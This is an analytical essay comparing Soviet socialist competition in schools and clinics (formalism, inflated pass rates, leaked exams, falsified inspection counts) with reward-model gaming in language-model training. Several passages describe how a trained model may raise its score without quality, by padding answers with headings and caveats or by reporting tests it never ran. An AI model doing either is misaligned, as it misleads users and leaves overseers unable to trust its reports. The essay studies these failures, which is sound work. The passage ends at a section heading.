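# Soviet Proxy Measures in Medicine and Education Compared with Reward-Model Gaming on Hard-to-Score Tasks

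## The question and the two systems being compared

Socialist competition, also called socialist emulation, was a system of organised contests in the Soviet Union. Workers, brigades and whole institutions pledged to exceed their plans, and officials ranked them and awarded titles and prizes. The contests began in industry in the 1920s and spread to almost every kind of workplace, including hospitals and schools. According to an online encyclopedia article, the criteria were easy to set and quantify in production but not in medicine, education or clerical work. In those fields, this led to formalism, meaning work that met the criteria in outward form only. It also led to a heavy weight on "social activism", such as party events and election campaigning, which had no connection with treating patients or teaching children.

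AI developers now face a problem that looks similar. They train language models with scores that stand in for qualities nobody can measure directly, and the models sometimes learn to raise the score in ways the developers did not want. If the Soviet account is right and the similarity is more than verbal, six decades of Soviet experience might help predict what this kind of training will produce.

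The account needs checking first, because the encyclopedia's editors have tagged the sentence about medicine and education "citation needed". Fedir Haienko writes in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Socialist competition* that contests imposed from above often ended in formality, deception and false records, but he does not single out doctors or teachers. Evidence for the claim therefore has to come from studies of Soviet schools and hospitals.

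### The non-production sphere

Soviet economists divided the workforce by whether it made material goods. *Political Economy*, a textbook from the Soviet Academy of Sciences' economics institute with figures up to 1954, places industry, farming, building, and the transport and trade that serve production on the material side. Labour there creates what the textbook calls the gross social product. State administration, culture, welfare and health services belong to the non-productive sphere. Work in that sphere counts as socially useful and even necessary, but it adds nothing to the product, and the state pays teachers and health workers out of what the productive branches yield.

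The doctrine favoured a small non-production sphere and mainly targeted overstaffed government offices for cuts. But the sphere's share of the workforce grew from 12.1% in 1940 to 15.3% in 1953 and 19.2% in 1963, according to the Soviet article *Laws of Development of the Nonproductive Sphere During the Transition to Communism*.

The division mattered to anyone who had to rank workplaces, because a steelworks had an output in tonnes and roubles. A clinic's output was the health of its patients, which changes slowly and for many reasons besides the clinic, and schools had much the same problem. In both, officials could readily count only activity, such as lessons given, beds filled and people present. Even a steelworks had some results that were hard to measure. In March 1978 the Magnitogorsk steelworks newspaper, Магнитогорский металл (1978), said that some of what competition achieved, such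 as workers' better schooling, skill and cultural horizons, was real but could not be measured directly in tonnes or roubles.

### How socialist competition worked

Haienko traces the contests to 1926, when the first "shock workers" pledged to raise the quantity and quality of their output. Siegelbaum, in *Shock Workers*, starts with the mass campaign of 1929, the year *Pravda* first published Lenin's 1917 article on competition. That May, the party's Central Committee made the trade unions responsible for organising the contests. Managers had to assist, and party bodies supervised.

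The procedure changed little afterwards. Planners gave a factory its target. The workforce answered with a higher "counter-plan", and brigades and individuals signed pledges, such as to produce more or waste less. One brigade or factory could challenge another, and the two sides signed an agreement. When the period ended, often on a public holiday or a Lenin anniversary, the organisers added up the results and announced the winners.

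Winners received banners, badges and a photograph on the honour board, and sometimes a holiday voucher or a better place in the queue for a flat. *Socialist Competition* (Deutscher, 1952) describes inefficient workers finding their names on a blackboard above the bench. In official theory, none of this was rivalry. Stalin declared in 1929 that capitalist competition meant the defeat of some and the domination of others, whereas in emulation the advanced workers helped the laggards. Deutscher thought this distinction was a cover for ordinary competition over wages, though he judged that competition largely necessary for Soviet industry at the time. The cash prizes in the contests could be trivial. At a zinc plant in Chelyabinsk in the Brezhnev years, the winning workshop got a bonus of one rouble per worker, and an individual could earn at most 20 roubles by fulfilling a personal pledge, against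 an average wage of 180.

From 1958 a new title, "shock worker of communist labour", extended the contest beyond work. Trade-union organisations awarded it for success in work and study together with good conduct in public affairs and private life, according to Gershberg's *The Movement of Collectives and Shock Workers Brigades of Communist Labour*, an entry in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*. Holders reported on their work regularly and kept the title if they met their pledges. By January 1972, on the unions' own figures, 42.5 million people were taking part, about half of all those in employment, and 19.6 million of them held the title. An observer could learn little about any one participant from a title that 46% of them held. Siegelbaum makes the same point about the original shock workers, whose title lost value as their numbers grew.

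The people who did the judging had their own reasons to want good results. In Siegelbaum's account, lower-level union, party and Komsomol (youth league) officials had to show leadership and record progress along lines their superiors had fixed in advance, and workers who hoped for favours or promotion went along. Few people close to the work stood to gain by exposing a hollow pledge. Participation itself became a figure to report. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine gives it as 58.1% of the working population in 1930 and 85% in 1957. At the Chelyabinsk tractor works it was 93% in 1979. Because taking part was nominally voluntary, high participation was supposed to show enthusiasm, but it is at least as good a sign of pressure to sign up.

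Competition in the non-production sphere used the same methods. Tomsk University challenged the universities of Kazan and Irkutsk to a contest between their departments of preventive medicine, and a Kazan professor, M. M. Gran, drew up fifteen points as a possible basis for it. *Socialist Competition of Preventive Departments at Universities*, a summary of his report, lists the points, which include starting classes on time, delivering 100% of the lecture programme, completing 100% of seminars and practical classes, raising attendance at lectures, equipping the department's offices and setting up museums of social hygiene. Some points are more substantive, such as encouraging students to study on their own, but none measures what a student had learned or how well a graduate could prevent disease. The list is evidence of what a conscientious organiser thought could be compared between medical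 departments, but the summary does not report how the departments behaved once they were being compared.

Industrial achievements in the Soviet Union could be as hollow as medical ones. Siegelbaum reports that many industrial competitions took place mainly on paper, or let managers get round the legal limits on compulsory overtime. In 1935 the miner Aleksei Stakhanov, after whom the Stakhanovite movement was named, beat his quota by a factor of 14.5. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, many of the records that followed were spurious, because the record-setters had other workers' help, better tools or easier requirements. In 1976 the management of the Chelyabinsk zinc plant complained about the individual pledges that every worker made. Many workers had copied out their ordinary duties and the workplace rules as pledges, and any figures they gave were often ones they had already reached.

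Workers had good reason to promise little. Shumylovych (2022), in *Communist attitude to work, 1960s*, notes that the state often cut pay rates when a brigade raised its output, despite promising not to. He describes the competition of the 1970s as an obligatory fiction. In December 1987, the central trade-union council revoked the rules that governed it.

So formalism was common where output was easy to count. If the encyclopedia's contrast holds, the distortion must have been worse or taken a different form in medicine and education, where there was no tonnage to check a pledge against.

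### How developers train a model on a score

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Learning these patterns is not enough to make it a good adviser or a careful researcher, so developers train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks.

Some tasks are checkable, meaning that a program can easily score them. It can compare a model's answer to a sum with the correct one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. But much of what people want from a model is hard to score. No program can reliably determine whether advice to someone with a sick parent was wise, whether an essay is good, or whether an open-ended investigation found what mattered. People can judge these hard-to-score tasks, with effort and some disagreement, but training involves far too many attempts for a person to read each one.

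Developers work around this with a reward model. They show people pairs of answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the reward model on those choices to predict which answer people would prefer and express that prediction as a number. The model being trained to answer requests, called the policy, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This cycle repeats many times, mostly without a human reading the answers. In another version, the score comes from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that a model checks the answer against. Gran's fifteen points could serve as a rubric if someone added weights.

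A reward model trained this way learns from people's judgements of answers and has no data on what happened to anyone who followed the advice. If the judges tended to favour long, confident answers, the model will score such answers higher whether or not they are more helpful. Checkable tasks have a milder version of the same weakness, so the two sorts of task differ only in degree. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests left out, much as a factory can meet its tonnage target with steel that nobody wants.

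### Five terms

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone scores in place of a quality nobody can measure directly. Lecture attendance, the seventh of Gran's points, is an example. A medical faculty wants students who understand hygiene, but it cannot measure understanding directly, so it counts how many students attend lectures.

Suppose an outside examiner also gives the students a short test every spring, and the result has no consequences for the students, the lecturer or the department. That test is an audit measure, a separate measure of quality that carries no reward. It shows how far the proxy has drifted from what it is supposed to measure. If attendance rises for three years and the test results don't change, the extra attendance has not improved understanding, or not in a way the test can detect.

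Now suppose the lecturer fills the hall by calling a register and then reads aloud from the textbook. This is formalism, which means meeting a criterion in outward form without serving its purpose. A colleague who marks absent students as present commits falsification, which means reporting a result that did not occur. The difference matters to anyone trying to stop either practice, because an inspector who visits the colleague's hall will find empty seats, while one who visits the first lecturer's hall will find it full, as the register records, and may leave satisfied.

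Gaming is any behaviour that raises a score without raising the quality the score stands for, whether or not there is an intention to deceive. It includes both formalism and falsification. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that look thorough, a policy may learn to pad thin answers with headings and caveats. This is formalism, because the headings and caveats are really on the page. A policy that reports running a test it never ran is engaging in falsification.

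### What "predict" could mean

The Soviet case could predict the behaviour of models in several senses, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The comparison could predict the kinds of gaming that occur. For this purpose, it is useful only if particular Soviet practices, such as the pledge that restates an existing duty, the full hall with no teaching in it, and the display of approved attitudes, have recognisable counterparts in models. Predicting only that some gaming will occur adds very little, since anyone who has worked under a bonus scheme would predict the same. Kinds of gaming found in only one of the two systems would count against the comparison.

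The comparison could also predict where gaming appears. According to the encyclopedia, formalism was worse in clinics and schools than in steelworks. If the same pattern holds for machines, models should game more on hard-to-score tasks than on checkable ones. This is difficult to test because hard-to-score tasks, by definition, lack the means of catching gaming that checkable tasks have. A low count of gaming on advice or essays might therefore mean that the models behaved well, or that nobody could detect the gaming. Only an audit measure can separate these possibilities, and the same difficulty applies to the Soviet records.

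The comparison could also predict which remedies fail. Soviet leaders knew about formalism and tried to correct it. In a 1971 resolution on improving socialist competition, quoted by Gershberg, the Central Committee told party and union bodies to be more demanding when they conferred and confirmed titles. By Siegelbaum's figures, the number of shock workers of communist labour then rose from 17.9 million in 1971 to 24 million in 1975. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov was still complaining that the contests were decided mainly by quantity and asking for more attention to quality. A developer who responds to gaming with stricter judges or a longer rubric is trying something similar, but whether to expect a similar result depends on why the Soviet corrections failed. If they failed because officials needed good figures for their own reports, that cause may have no equivalent in a training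 run, but if they failed because there was no direct measure of quality, the developer has the same problem.

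## Social activism as a criterion, and what formalism was

Soviet officials judged schools, clinics and medical faculties partly on proxies, such as lecture attendance, and partly on things the state wanted regardless of whether they made anyone a better doctor or teacher, such as taking part in political campaigns. Both could earn points on the same list. A proxy fails when people game it, but a school that cancels arithmetic so that pupils can bring in the harvest has done what somebody asked. Its pupils miss arithmetic because the harvest is a competing goal.

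### What Gran proposed to compare

Gran's fifteen points for university departments of preventive medicine appeared in the *Kazan Medical Journal* in 1929, the first year of the mass campaign. Two issues earlier, *About socialist competition* (Pleshitser, 1929) had introduced the subject to the journal's readers by quoting a party appeal to catch up with the advanced capitalist countries in technology and output. Gran had to work out what catching up could mean for people who taught hygiene.

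The English summary of his report garbles the fourth point. The other fourteen points can be grouped by how a visiting judge could have used them.

| What a judge could do | Points in Gran's list |
|---|---|
| Count it | Starting on time and giving every lecture (1); completing every seminar and practical class (2); lecture attendance (7); putting graduate students to work (8); bringing in "nominees" (9) |
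| Look at it | Offices and equipment (12); museums of social hygiene (13); a workbook and compendium (14); written programmes, staffing plans and budgets (15) |
| Assess it only by knowing the teaching and research | Tying practical classes to summer placements (3); links with clinical and theoretical departments (5); students' independent study (6); supervision of students' research (10); the department's own research (11) |

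The nominees were probably people from worker or peasant families whom the authorities were promoting into academic posts. The sorting is rough, because the second point also includes running practical classes alongside the lectures instead of in separate blocks, which is a real change in teaching, and a link with a clinic may be nothing more than a signed agreement. Still, a judge could have checked nine of the fourteen points in an afternoon without questioning any students.

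None of the fourteen mentions meetings, election work or party campaigns. Politics comes in through the contest's general platform, which *Socialist Competition of Preventive Departments at Universities* describes as the "best and fastest" implementation of the reform of higher education. Грибовский's *Реформа высшей медицинской школы на рубеже 1920–1930-х годов* studied that reform at Tomsk, the challenger in this contest. It found that the reform often produced institutes that could not survive, that students were not ready for the new teaching methods, and that many of the hasty innovations soon disappeared. Rewarding speed was therefore risky, because a department could have won by being first to adopt a change that was later abandoned.

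Other medical bodies asked for activism openly. *V All-Union Congress of Medical Sections* (Pleshchitzer, 1929) quotes a resolution that doctors should devote all their strength to the party's plan "both in the field of his direct work and in broad public activities". The resolution treats public activity as a duty alongside medical work, without claiming that it improves that work. *Socialist construction and training of medical personnel* (Zuckerman and Vinnikov) quotes a resolution from a congress of health departments that comes closer to merging the two, listing the "socio-political instability" of some staff alongside insufficient training as a deficiency in their quality.

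### Campaigns in place of lessons

Soviet schools had an activist curriculum before they had socialist competition. After 1917 the Commissariat of Enlightenment, the education ministry of the Russian republic, discouraged marks, homework and examinations, and wanted pupils to join campaigns against illiteracy, religion and alcohol. In the early and mid-1920s it also recommended replacing school subjects with "complexes", broad themes such as "Rural Life" or "Preparation for Winter". Holmes (1984), in *Soviet Schoolteachers and Moscow*, compared these instructions with inspectors' findings, government surveys and the teachers' press to see what happened in the classroom.

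Most teachers changed little about their teaching. Many openly kept to separate subjects. Others produced what officials called "sedentary complexes", in which pupils took up the required theme but then worked through the usual material in the usual way, at their desks. This was a very pure case of formalism, because the theme was on the timetable but did not serve its purpose of bringing the school into contact with the life around it.

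But these teachers thought they were serving their pupils, who in their view needed to learn to read, write and count. Most parents agreed. One young teacher, sent to a remote school with a single blackboard for three classes, asked her director how to apply the complexes. He told her that the programme was on the table and she had a head on her shoulders. By winter she had put the programme under her bed. When a criterion is badly designed, or impossible to meet with the equipment at hand, complying in appearance only can protect the work from it. Formalism always fails to serve someone's purpose, but that purpose may not be the one pupils or patients care about.

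The Commissariat first blamed the teachers. It told them to read more and study its directives, and complained of "reactionary tendencies" among them. In 1926 and 1927 it made some concessions. In September 1929 Andrei Bubnov, who had run the party's propaganda department and the political administration of the Red Army, became commissar. For two years Moscow insisted on the "project method", in which pupils were to learn their subjects by carrying out parts of the campaigns that accompanied the First Five-Year Plan. A project could mean draining a swamp to fight disease, teaching adults to read, mobilising voters for a local election or giving a day's labour to a collective farm.

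One advocate expected projects to end sedentary complexes. A class could study the complex "our village" at its desks, but improving the village's livestock required leaving the classroom. The reformers had noticed that teachers were meeting the old criterion only nominally, and they replaced it with one that required a visible act outdoors.

Schools in one district reported destroying 1,434 gophers. Gophers eat crops, so local farmers benefited if the count was accurate. As a measure of schooling, the figure is close to worthless, because a teacher could raise it by letting children miss more lessons. But supporters of the project method wanted schools to take part in what they called the cultural revolution, so they saw campaign work as a goal in itself rather than a stand-in for schooling. V. N. Shul'gin, one of the most vocal of them, looked forward to the "withering away of the school"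 as education merged with life.

Many teachers avoided projects too. Holmes thinks a majority may have done so, but his evidence for these years is largely complaints by the method's supporters, at a time when speakers and writers had become more reluctant to discuss failures. The teachers had practical reasons. They lacked tools and training, and parents wanted "lessons, bells and books". In the countryside a project often meant helping the authorities to seize grain or force peasants into collective farms, and peasants threatened and attacked teachers who took part, and killed some. Whatever its faults, much of this activism was real work that somebody had to do, and village organisations already had teachers collecting the agricultural tax, keeping minutes, doing accounts and standing by the telephone.

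On 25 August 1931 the party's Central Committee condemned the project method as "thoughtless scheming with methods" and demanded new curricula in physics, chemistry, mathematics and language. In 1928 and 1929 it had told schools both to raise academic standards, so that their graduates could cope in technical colleges and universities, and to make elementary education part of a mass political campaign. The 1931 resolution put academic standards ahead of political campaigning, but schools still had to do socially useful work and maintain workshops.

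### Titles and attestations

From 1958 the movement for communist labour attached the same two demands to a title. Brigade members made moral pledges as well as production pledges, which Shumylovych describes as a first in socialist competition. They promised to learn to live in a communist way, to help one another at work and at home, and to fight "remnants of the past" in people's minds. The movement's model was Valentina Gaganova, who left a leading brigade for a lagging one at lower pay. By the official account, she soon made the lagging brigade a leading one. Officials celebrated the move as her own selfless initiative, although the party committee had asked her to make it.

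Judges could check a brigade's output, but they had no comparable way to check whether its members were living in a communist way. In 1971, after thirteen years of moral pledges, the Central Committee responded to the resulting problems with a decree calling for titles to be awarded more strictly. The Committee also complained that officials underestimated moral incentives and applied moral encouragement inconsistently.

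The First Leningrad Medical Institute, a large medical school and teaching hospital, printed its pledges in its staff newspaper (1-й Ленинградский медицинский институт, 1973). For the previous year it reported 122 scientific articles published ahead of schedule, 35 new teaching aids beyond the plan, and 660 students who had spent the summer working on building sites, at the harvest in Astrakhan and on repairs to the institute. For 1973 its clinics promised to adopt more than 40 new methods of diagnosis and treatment and more than 10 new drugs, again beyond the plan. The institute also pledged, in a single sentence, to improve students' theoretical and professional training and their "socio-political activity".

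Several of these activities were useful, and some were themselves medical care. Specialists and final-year students examined farm machinery operators and factory workers, and 164 young medics went out as doctors to the student building brigades. But the pledges include no figure for patients who recovered, and a clinic could meet its target for new methods by introducing methods that were no better than the old ones.

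By the end of the decade the institute had 1,730 shock workers of communist labour, almost two in five of its staff. At a union conference reported in the same newspaper (1-й Ленинградский медицинский институт, 1979), the chairman of the union committee praised them as skilled specialists who were also active in public life. He attributed the best results in the contest to close contact between the union, the party organisation and the management. He also admitted that competition had not become part of daily work and that nobody supervised it constantly.

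Young staff at the institute were supposed to attend a "socio-political attestation", a review of their political knowledge and public work. Nurses and orderlies came, but doctors stayed away, saying that they were busy or that it was awkward to speak openly in front of junior staff. This worried the institute's ideological commission because it wanted doctors to take part in political life. Its members don't seem to have treated attendance as a proxy for professional quality, which would have ranked the orderlies above the doctors. They resolved to work on the doctors individually, then reviewed whether each department had met its plan for newspaper subscriptions.

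The practice lasted almost as long as its rules. *Role of socialist competition in increasing the effectiveness of the work*, an article about medical schools, appeared in a Ukrainian medical journal in November 1987, a month before the trade unions revoked the rules of the contest.

### Nurses as activists

Nurses faced a different demand for activism, because the state treated kindness to patients as part of communist morality. Grant (2022) traces this theme from the 1950s to the 1980s in *Soviet Nightingales*. The nursing press called for nurses with a "big heart", hospitals held best-nurse contests, and councils of senior nurses carried out "raids" on wards to catch lapses in discipline. In the early 1980s the contests rewarded cultured behaviour and a "communist attitude to work". By 1984 pay was so low that half of all junior and mid-level medical posts were vacant.

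One nurse's dismissal case involved both professional and social criteria. Anna Ivanova started work in the gynaecology department of Moscow's Botkin hospital in 1975. Her superiors accused her of failing to follow doctors' instructions, misinforming doctors about medication, forgetting to take notes on critically ill patients, and not taking part in the social life of the collective. The first three charges would justify removing a nurse anywhere, so the hospital would hardly have needed the fourth, which has no bearing on her patients. Its inclusion suggests that managers considered participation part of the job.

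Another group of nurses did their activism by caring for patients, so the encyclopedia's remark that activism had no connection with treating patients is wrong about them. Around 1960 the Soviet Red Cross set up about 200 "nurse bureaus" in ten large cities. It called their members activists, and they included students, housewives and pensioners who had taken its courses. They visited four or five sick people a day who lived alone, spending an hour or more with each, and gave injections, changed dressings, and washed and fed them for free. In 1974 there were 3,295 visiting nurses, and most of their patients were disabled veterans. One patient wrote to the Georgian Red Cross that her nurse had a warm soul and that all her sores were hidden when the nurse came. Soviet letters of thanks followed conventions, and Grant warns that much of the praise was formulaic, but the injections these nurses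 gave at home were real care.

Grant also found many nurses who wanted to be better at their work and said so. Nurses at a sanatorium in Sochi read scientific articles and trained in two or three specialities in 1959 and 1960. Valentina Sarkisova, who later led the Russian Nurses Association, recalled that she and her colleagues in Stavropol attended courses in the 1960s because they wanted to improve their qualifications. In 1968, two nurses from Kuibyshev called for formal grading of nurses' skills, with higher pay to match. The Health Ministry did not issue a decree on this until the 1970s, and then only on a limited scale. Krasnodar had 400 places a year on further training courses for 31,000 medical workers. These nurses were not looking for ways to seem good at nursing, and the shortage of courses held them back more than any lack of zeal. The nurse councils that ran the raids also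 gave them somewhere to press for what they needed.

### Form, fraud and sincerity

The best-known account of how people lived with all this is *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), by the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak. He argues that the language and rituals of official life became fixed after Stalin's death. Officials copied the phrasing of earlier speeches, and reproducing the form exactly became more important than meaning what it literally stated. Yurchak borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what an utterance states and what someone does by making it. At a meeting of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, members raised their hands for a resolution that few had listened to. The vote showed little about their opinions, but by voting they confirmed that they were normal members of a normal organisation, and everyone could get on with life. Since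 nobody examined the literal meaning of these rituals, people were free to give them their own.

Yurchak's Komsomol cases include three things that look identical in a report to the district office. Raising a hand without listening is formalism, because the vote did take place. Some organisers went further and falsified the record. With the members' agreement, they reported a discussion that had not happened so that everybody could go home. A Komsomol secretary at a Leningrad research institute, whom Yurchak calls Andrei, divided his duties into pure formality and "work with meaning". He did the formalities with as little effort as possible and put his energy into the work he believed in, which he also did in the Komsomol's name and often with the same paperwork.

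A person could therefore do all three in a single week, and we cannot tell from the records in what proportion. Yurchak also rejects the idea that everyone was pretending. In a passage that Grant quotes, he writes that values such as equality, altruism and education "were of genuine importance" to many citizens, even if they did not always live by them. Grant also cites other scholars' less generous finding that people treated such values as "values for others". Yurchak's informants were mostly educated city people of the last Soviet generation recalling their youth, and his account fits a Leningrad institute in 1980 better than a village school in 1925. The teachers with their sedentary complexes understood what the Commissariat meant and disagreed with it.

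### A proxy or a competing goal

One way to tell a proxy from a competing goal is that a scorer would drop a proxy on learning that it made no difference to treatment or teaching, but would keep an activity wanted for its own sake. The closest thing to a test came in 1931, when the Central Committee decided that projects were crowding out academic teaching and abolished them, but kept socially useful work. The 1929 resolution on doctors, the 1971 decree and the Leningrad commission's worries also indicate that activism was mainly something the state wanted in addition to good medicine and good teaching, unlike the pass rates and bed-days that officials also counted.

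People who read the results could still treat activism as a proxy for professional quality. A patient or ministry official who took the title "shock worker of communist labour" as a sign of a good doctor was relying partly on a record of meetings attended, whatever the party had intended. A contest that adds points for campaigning to points for care can also rank an average nurse who campaigns above an excellent one who does not. The complaint about activism is justified here, and it concerns how the criteria were combined. The same problem can arise with a rubric for training a language model. If a developer wants courteous answers and awards points for courtesy, badly set weights may let a courteous wrong answer outscore a blunt correct one, without any gaming by the model.

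The state also had trouble measuring the competing goal, genuine political commitment. Its officials used proxies they could count, such as attendance at attestations, newspaper subscriptions and raised hands, and people gamed these in the ways Yurchak describes. Much of what Soviet critics called formalism in social activism was therefore a failure to measure commitment, and it harmed patients and pupils mainly through the hours it took.

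Soviet schools also handled the two goals by giving conduct a separate mark. They introduced behaviour grades in 1944 and simplified them in 1970, according to Meduza's *Russia’s schools are introducing a grade for behavior*. With a separate mark, bad behaviour does not lower a pupil's mathematics mark, which can still show that the pupil is good at algebra. The final examinations were an exception to this separation, because a pupil with an unsatisfactory behaviour grade could not sit them and left with only a certificate of attendance. The authorities abolished the grades in March 1989. In January 2026 Russia's Education Ministry announced that they would return on 1 September for every year of school and would cover obedience to teachers, participation in school activities and "socially useful labor". A deputy minister justified them by citing the development of pupils' personalities,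 respect for traditional values and the dignity of teachers. She was defending conduct as a goal in its own right, but teachers will still have to grade it by what they can see pupils do, and a pupil can attend a clean-up day without doing any work.

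## Pass rates in Soviet schools and a test that carried no reward

Keeping conduct out of the mathematics mark helps only if the mark measures mathematics. Soviet teachers marked pupils from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest pass, and officials used the marks to calculate a pass rate, the share of pupils who were not failing. The pass rate at least concerned schoolwork, unlike the number of gophers, which schools counted under the project method. But officials judged teachers by the pass rate, and the same teachers gave the marks.

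The state made marks and examinations more important during the war. It brought back the five-point scale in January 1944, and from the 1944/45 school year it required examinations at the end of the fourth, seventh and tenth years. Богуславский (2020), in *Советская школа победила фашистскую школу. Советский учитель победил немецкого учителя-фашиста*, describes these examinations as a form of state control over the quality of teaching. A 2 could therefore be awkward for a pupil's teachers and their superiors. A 5 could matter a great deal to the pupil, because outstanding school-leavers received gold and silver medals and could then enter higher education without an entrance examination.

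### Who checked the marks

In March 1946 N. G. Dairi, who had taught history for eight years and knew a number of schools in and around Moscow, wrote to Stalin about what was wrong with them. Dairi complained that the head, the deputy head, and district and regional inspectors were all supposed to check a teacher's lessons and marks, but the head, the deputy and the district inspector were themselves responsible for that teacher's results.

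According to Dairi, an individual teacher could have seven to fifteen failing pupils in the middle of the year without much alarm. At that rate, a head with twenty teachers would have between 140 and 300 failing marks in the school, and Dairi called such a total completely intolerable to a head. Heads therefore tended to favour "stretching" the marks and sometimes flatly demanded it. They asked teachers to turn a 2 into a 3 if the pupil was failing only that subject, and a 4 into a 5 if it was the pupil's only mark below the top.

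Nobody offered teachers money for raising pass rates. Their pay depended on how many lessons they taught, their education and their length of service, so a careless teacher with a heavy timetable could earn more than an excellent one. The pressure to raise pass rates came from superiors who had to report the overall figure.

Checkers who wanted honest marks still had trouble working out what those marks should be. Heads and inspectors usually knew one subject well but had to check all of them. Dairi had seen qualified mathematicians, chemists and physicists observe history and geography lessons. These observers noticed how briskly the pupils answered and how the teacher had structured the lesson, but they could not tell whether the content was right or how deeply the pupils knew it. Even a good deputy head sat in on only 200 to 250 lessons a year. In a school of twenty classes, that meant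 about one visit a year to each subject in each class.

Heads found it much easier to check work outside lessons, because they could easily establish whether an excursion had taken place. Dairi wrote that teachers took the easiest course, putting their effort into excursions, evening events and public work, and preparing their lessons less. Some teachers with state awards were a great help to the village soviet and the collective farm but produced barely literate pupils. When failing marks increased, the head demanded extra classes and visits to parents, who might live four to seven kilometres away, so teachers had even less time to prepare lessons. Dairi was arguing for a reform, and he admitted that he had drawn this picture rather sharply. But he had no obvious reason to invent the requests to change marks, which reflected badly on his own profession.

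Dairi proposed a state school inspectorate, separate from the local education departments. Each inspector would check only the subject he knew, visit every class about five times a year, and sometimes set his own tests. This would have largely separated the people who judged schools from the people who were responsible for them. In the same letter, however, Dairi asked for bonuses of 20% to 50% of annual pay for teachers with good results, and he expected the new inspections to help decide who deserved them. The independent check would then have become another proxy, with more money depending on it than on the old one. Dairi thought any deception would be easy to uncover.

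### From 20% failing to 1%

In *Russian Mathematics Education After 1991*, Karp (2020) writes that a class in which 15% to 20% of pupils failed was not unheard of in the 1940s, because the authorities were fighting "window dressing" as well as low achievement. By the late 1970s and 1980s, even a 1% or 2% failure rate had become undesirable. Karp was a teacher, textbook author and administrator in the system he describes.

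These percentages describe how much failure officials would tolerate, so they are not evidence of whether pupils knew more or less than before. Dairi's letter shows that there was pressure in the earlier period too. *Перевірки у загальноосвітніх школах УРСР у другій половині 1940–1980-х рр* (Lavrut, 2024), an archival study of school inspections in Soviet Ukraine, cites a similar complaint from 1945. The inspector K. Zalisky wanted an end to "formal-clerical methods", meaning the use of pass rates as the only criterion of a teacher's or school's work. In the 1940s, though, a teacher who failed a fifth of a class could still point to the campaign against window dressing.

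Karp attributes the change to the 1977 constitution, which guaranteed universal compulsory secondary education. That December the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a decree on schools, *О дальнейшем совершенствовании обучения, воспитания учащихся общеобразовательных школ* (ЦК КПСС и Совет Министров СССР, 1977). It declared the move to universal secondary education complete and called this an outstanding achievement of the party and the people. After that, a school head who reported many failing students was contradicting an official claim of success.

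People at the time called the result percentomania. Teachers gave pupils higher marks than the official norms justified so that the class and school, and in turn the district and city, would show better results. Everyone involved gained, at least in the short run. The pupil passed, the teacher avoided a dispute, and the officials above them had a better figure to report to their superiors. The only obvious harm came years later, when the pupil entered a job or course that required the missing knowledge.

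Final examinations might have exposed inflated marks, but Karp remembers that in Leningrad, for about ten years from the second half of the 1970s, both teachers and pupils learned the problems in the mathematics finals for ordinary schools several days in advance. He calls such practices a "virtually open racket". He relies on his memory of one city and warns readers against treating his experience as universal. But he was teaching mathematics at the time, and a teacher of the subject would have found it hard to miss a leak that reached pupils year after year.

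Percentomania and the leaks were different kinds of gaming. Raising a failing 2 to a passing 3 was falsification, though a teacher who had marked a borderline answer generously might not have seen it that way. The leaks produced formalism, because pupils who had seen the problems in advance did write correct solutions.

Karp also recalls a talk at the education ministry by V. D. Shadrikov, one of the heads of Soviet education at the time. Officially, virtually 99% of pupils in Russia learned elementary calculus. Shadrikov said that even 50% would have been wonderful, but that nobody knew what results schools had achieved because the information did not exist.

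After years of rewards for high pass rates, 99% of pupils passed, so the ministry could not use the rate to tell good schools from bad ones or to judge whether a new textbook had helped. Nor could it use the rate to work out how many pupils knew calculus, which a minister would have had to find out before trying to improve how it was taught.

### Checks from outside the classroom

Universities and institutes held their own entrance examinations, and their examiners had no school's pass rate to protect. Mariya Boyko, a historian of Soviet mathematics education, describes the results of 1977 and 1978 in the column CSHPM Notes. Between 85% and 88% of the applicants could not prove theorems about the general notion of a derivative, and many could not explain the difference between a parallelogram and a rhombus. These applicants had probably done better at school than most students.

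The 85% should not be compared directly with the official 99%, however, because having "learned elementary calculus" can mean either being able to carry out the procedures or understanding why they work. Most of the same applicants could compute simple integrals, and one examiner found that they could generally differentiate and integrate within the limits of the school course. An official who wanted a high figure could count that as having learned calculus without lying.

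The examinations are also weak evidence about inflated marks, because schools had recently adopted a new and much more abstract curriculum, designed under the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Applicants were worse than their predecessors at routine technique but better at some problems that needed intuition. Boyko argues that in a culture of constant growth, the fall in marks mattered more to people than its causes. Educators, officials and the public called for another curriculum reform.

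School inspectors sometimes set their own tests, which allow a more direct comparison. Lavrut found that almost 20% of 1,973 pupils in Vinnytsia region failed the inspectors' tests around 1984, and that the marks differed from those their teachers had been giving. She also reports another set of results in which 21 of 163 pupils (13%) failed in Ukrainian. Both failure rates are close to what Karp describes as tolerable in the 1940s and far above the 1% or 2% that schools were later supposed to stay below.

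The inspectors in Vinnytsia blamed teachers' "liberalism" in marking, their poor knowledge of the marking criteria and a lack of proper supervision. They recommended more effective inspection. None of these explanations addresses the supervisors' own need for high marks, which Dairi had described almost forty years earlier.

More inspection also created more targets to meet. By the 1970s deputy heads had a quota of lessons to observe. Inspectors reprimanded one deputy in Vinnytsia region who had observed 116 lessons by the time of their visit, against a norm of 216. Another, M. Sandul of the Verbka secondary school, observed 86 lessons in a year but reported 147 to the district. Managers at a third school did attend the lessons, but in December 1977 an inspector found that their notes made the same recommendations for every lesson, and he wondered whether they were a template.

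Good results on a test could mislead inspectors too. In a school at Sofiivka in Mykolaiv region, pupils of a Ukrainian teacher with more than twenty years' experience always answered questions with their textbooks open. Yet pupils in three of her classes scored mostly 4s and 5s on the tests. It was only because the inspectors had also watched her teach that they could conclude that the pupils were not used to working on their own and that she had made the tests worthless as a check on knowledge.

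Inspectors' tests were better evidence than teachers' marks, but they still had consequences for the school. Inspectors wrote up the faults they found, set a deadline for correcting them and came back to check. Teachers therefore had a strong reason to want their pupils to do well on the tests.

### The diagnostic test of October 1992

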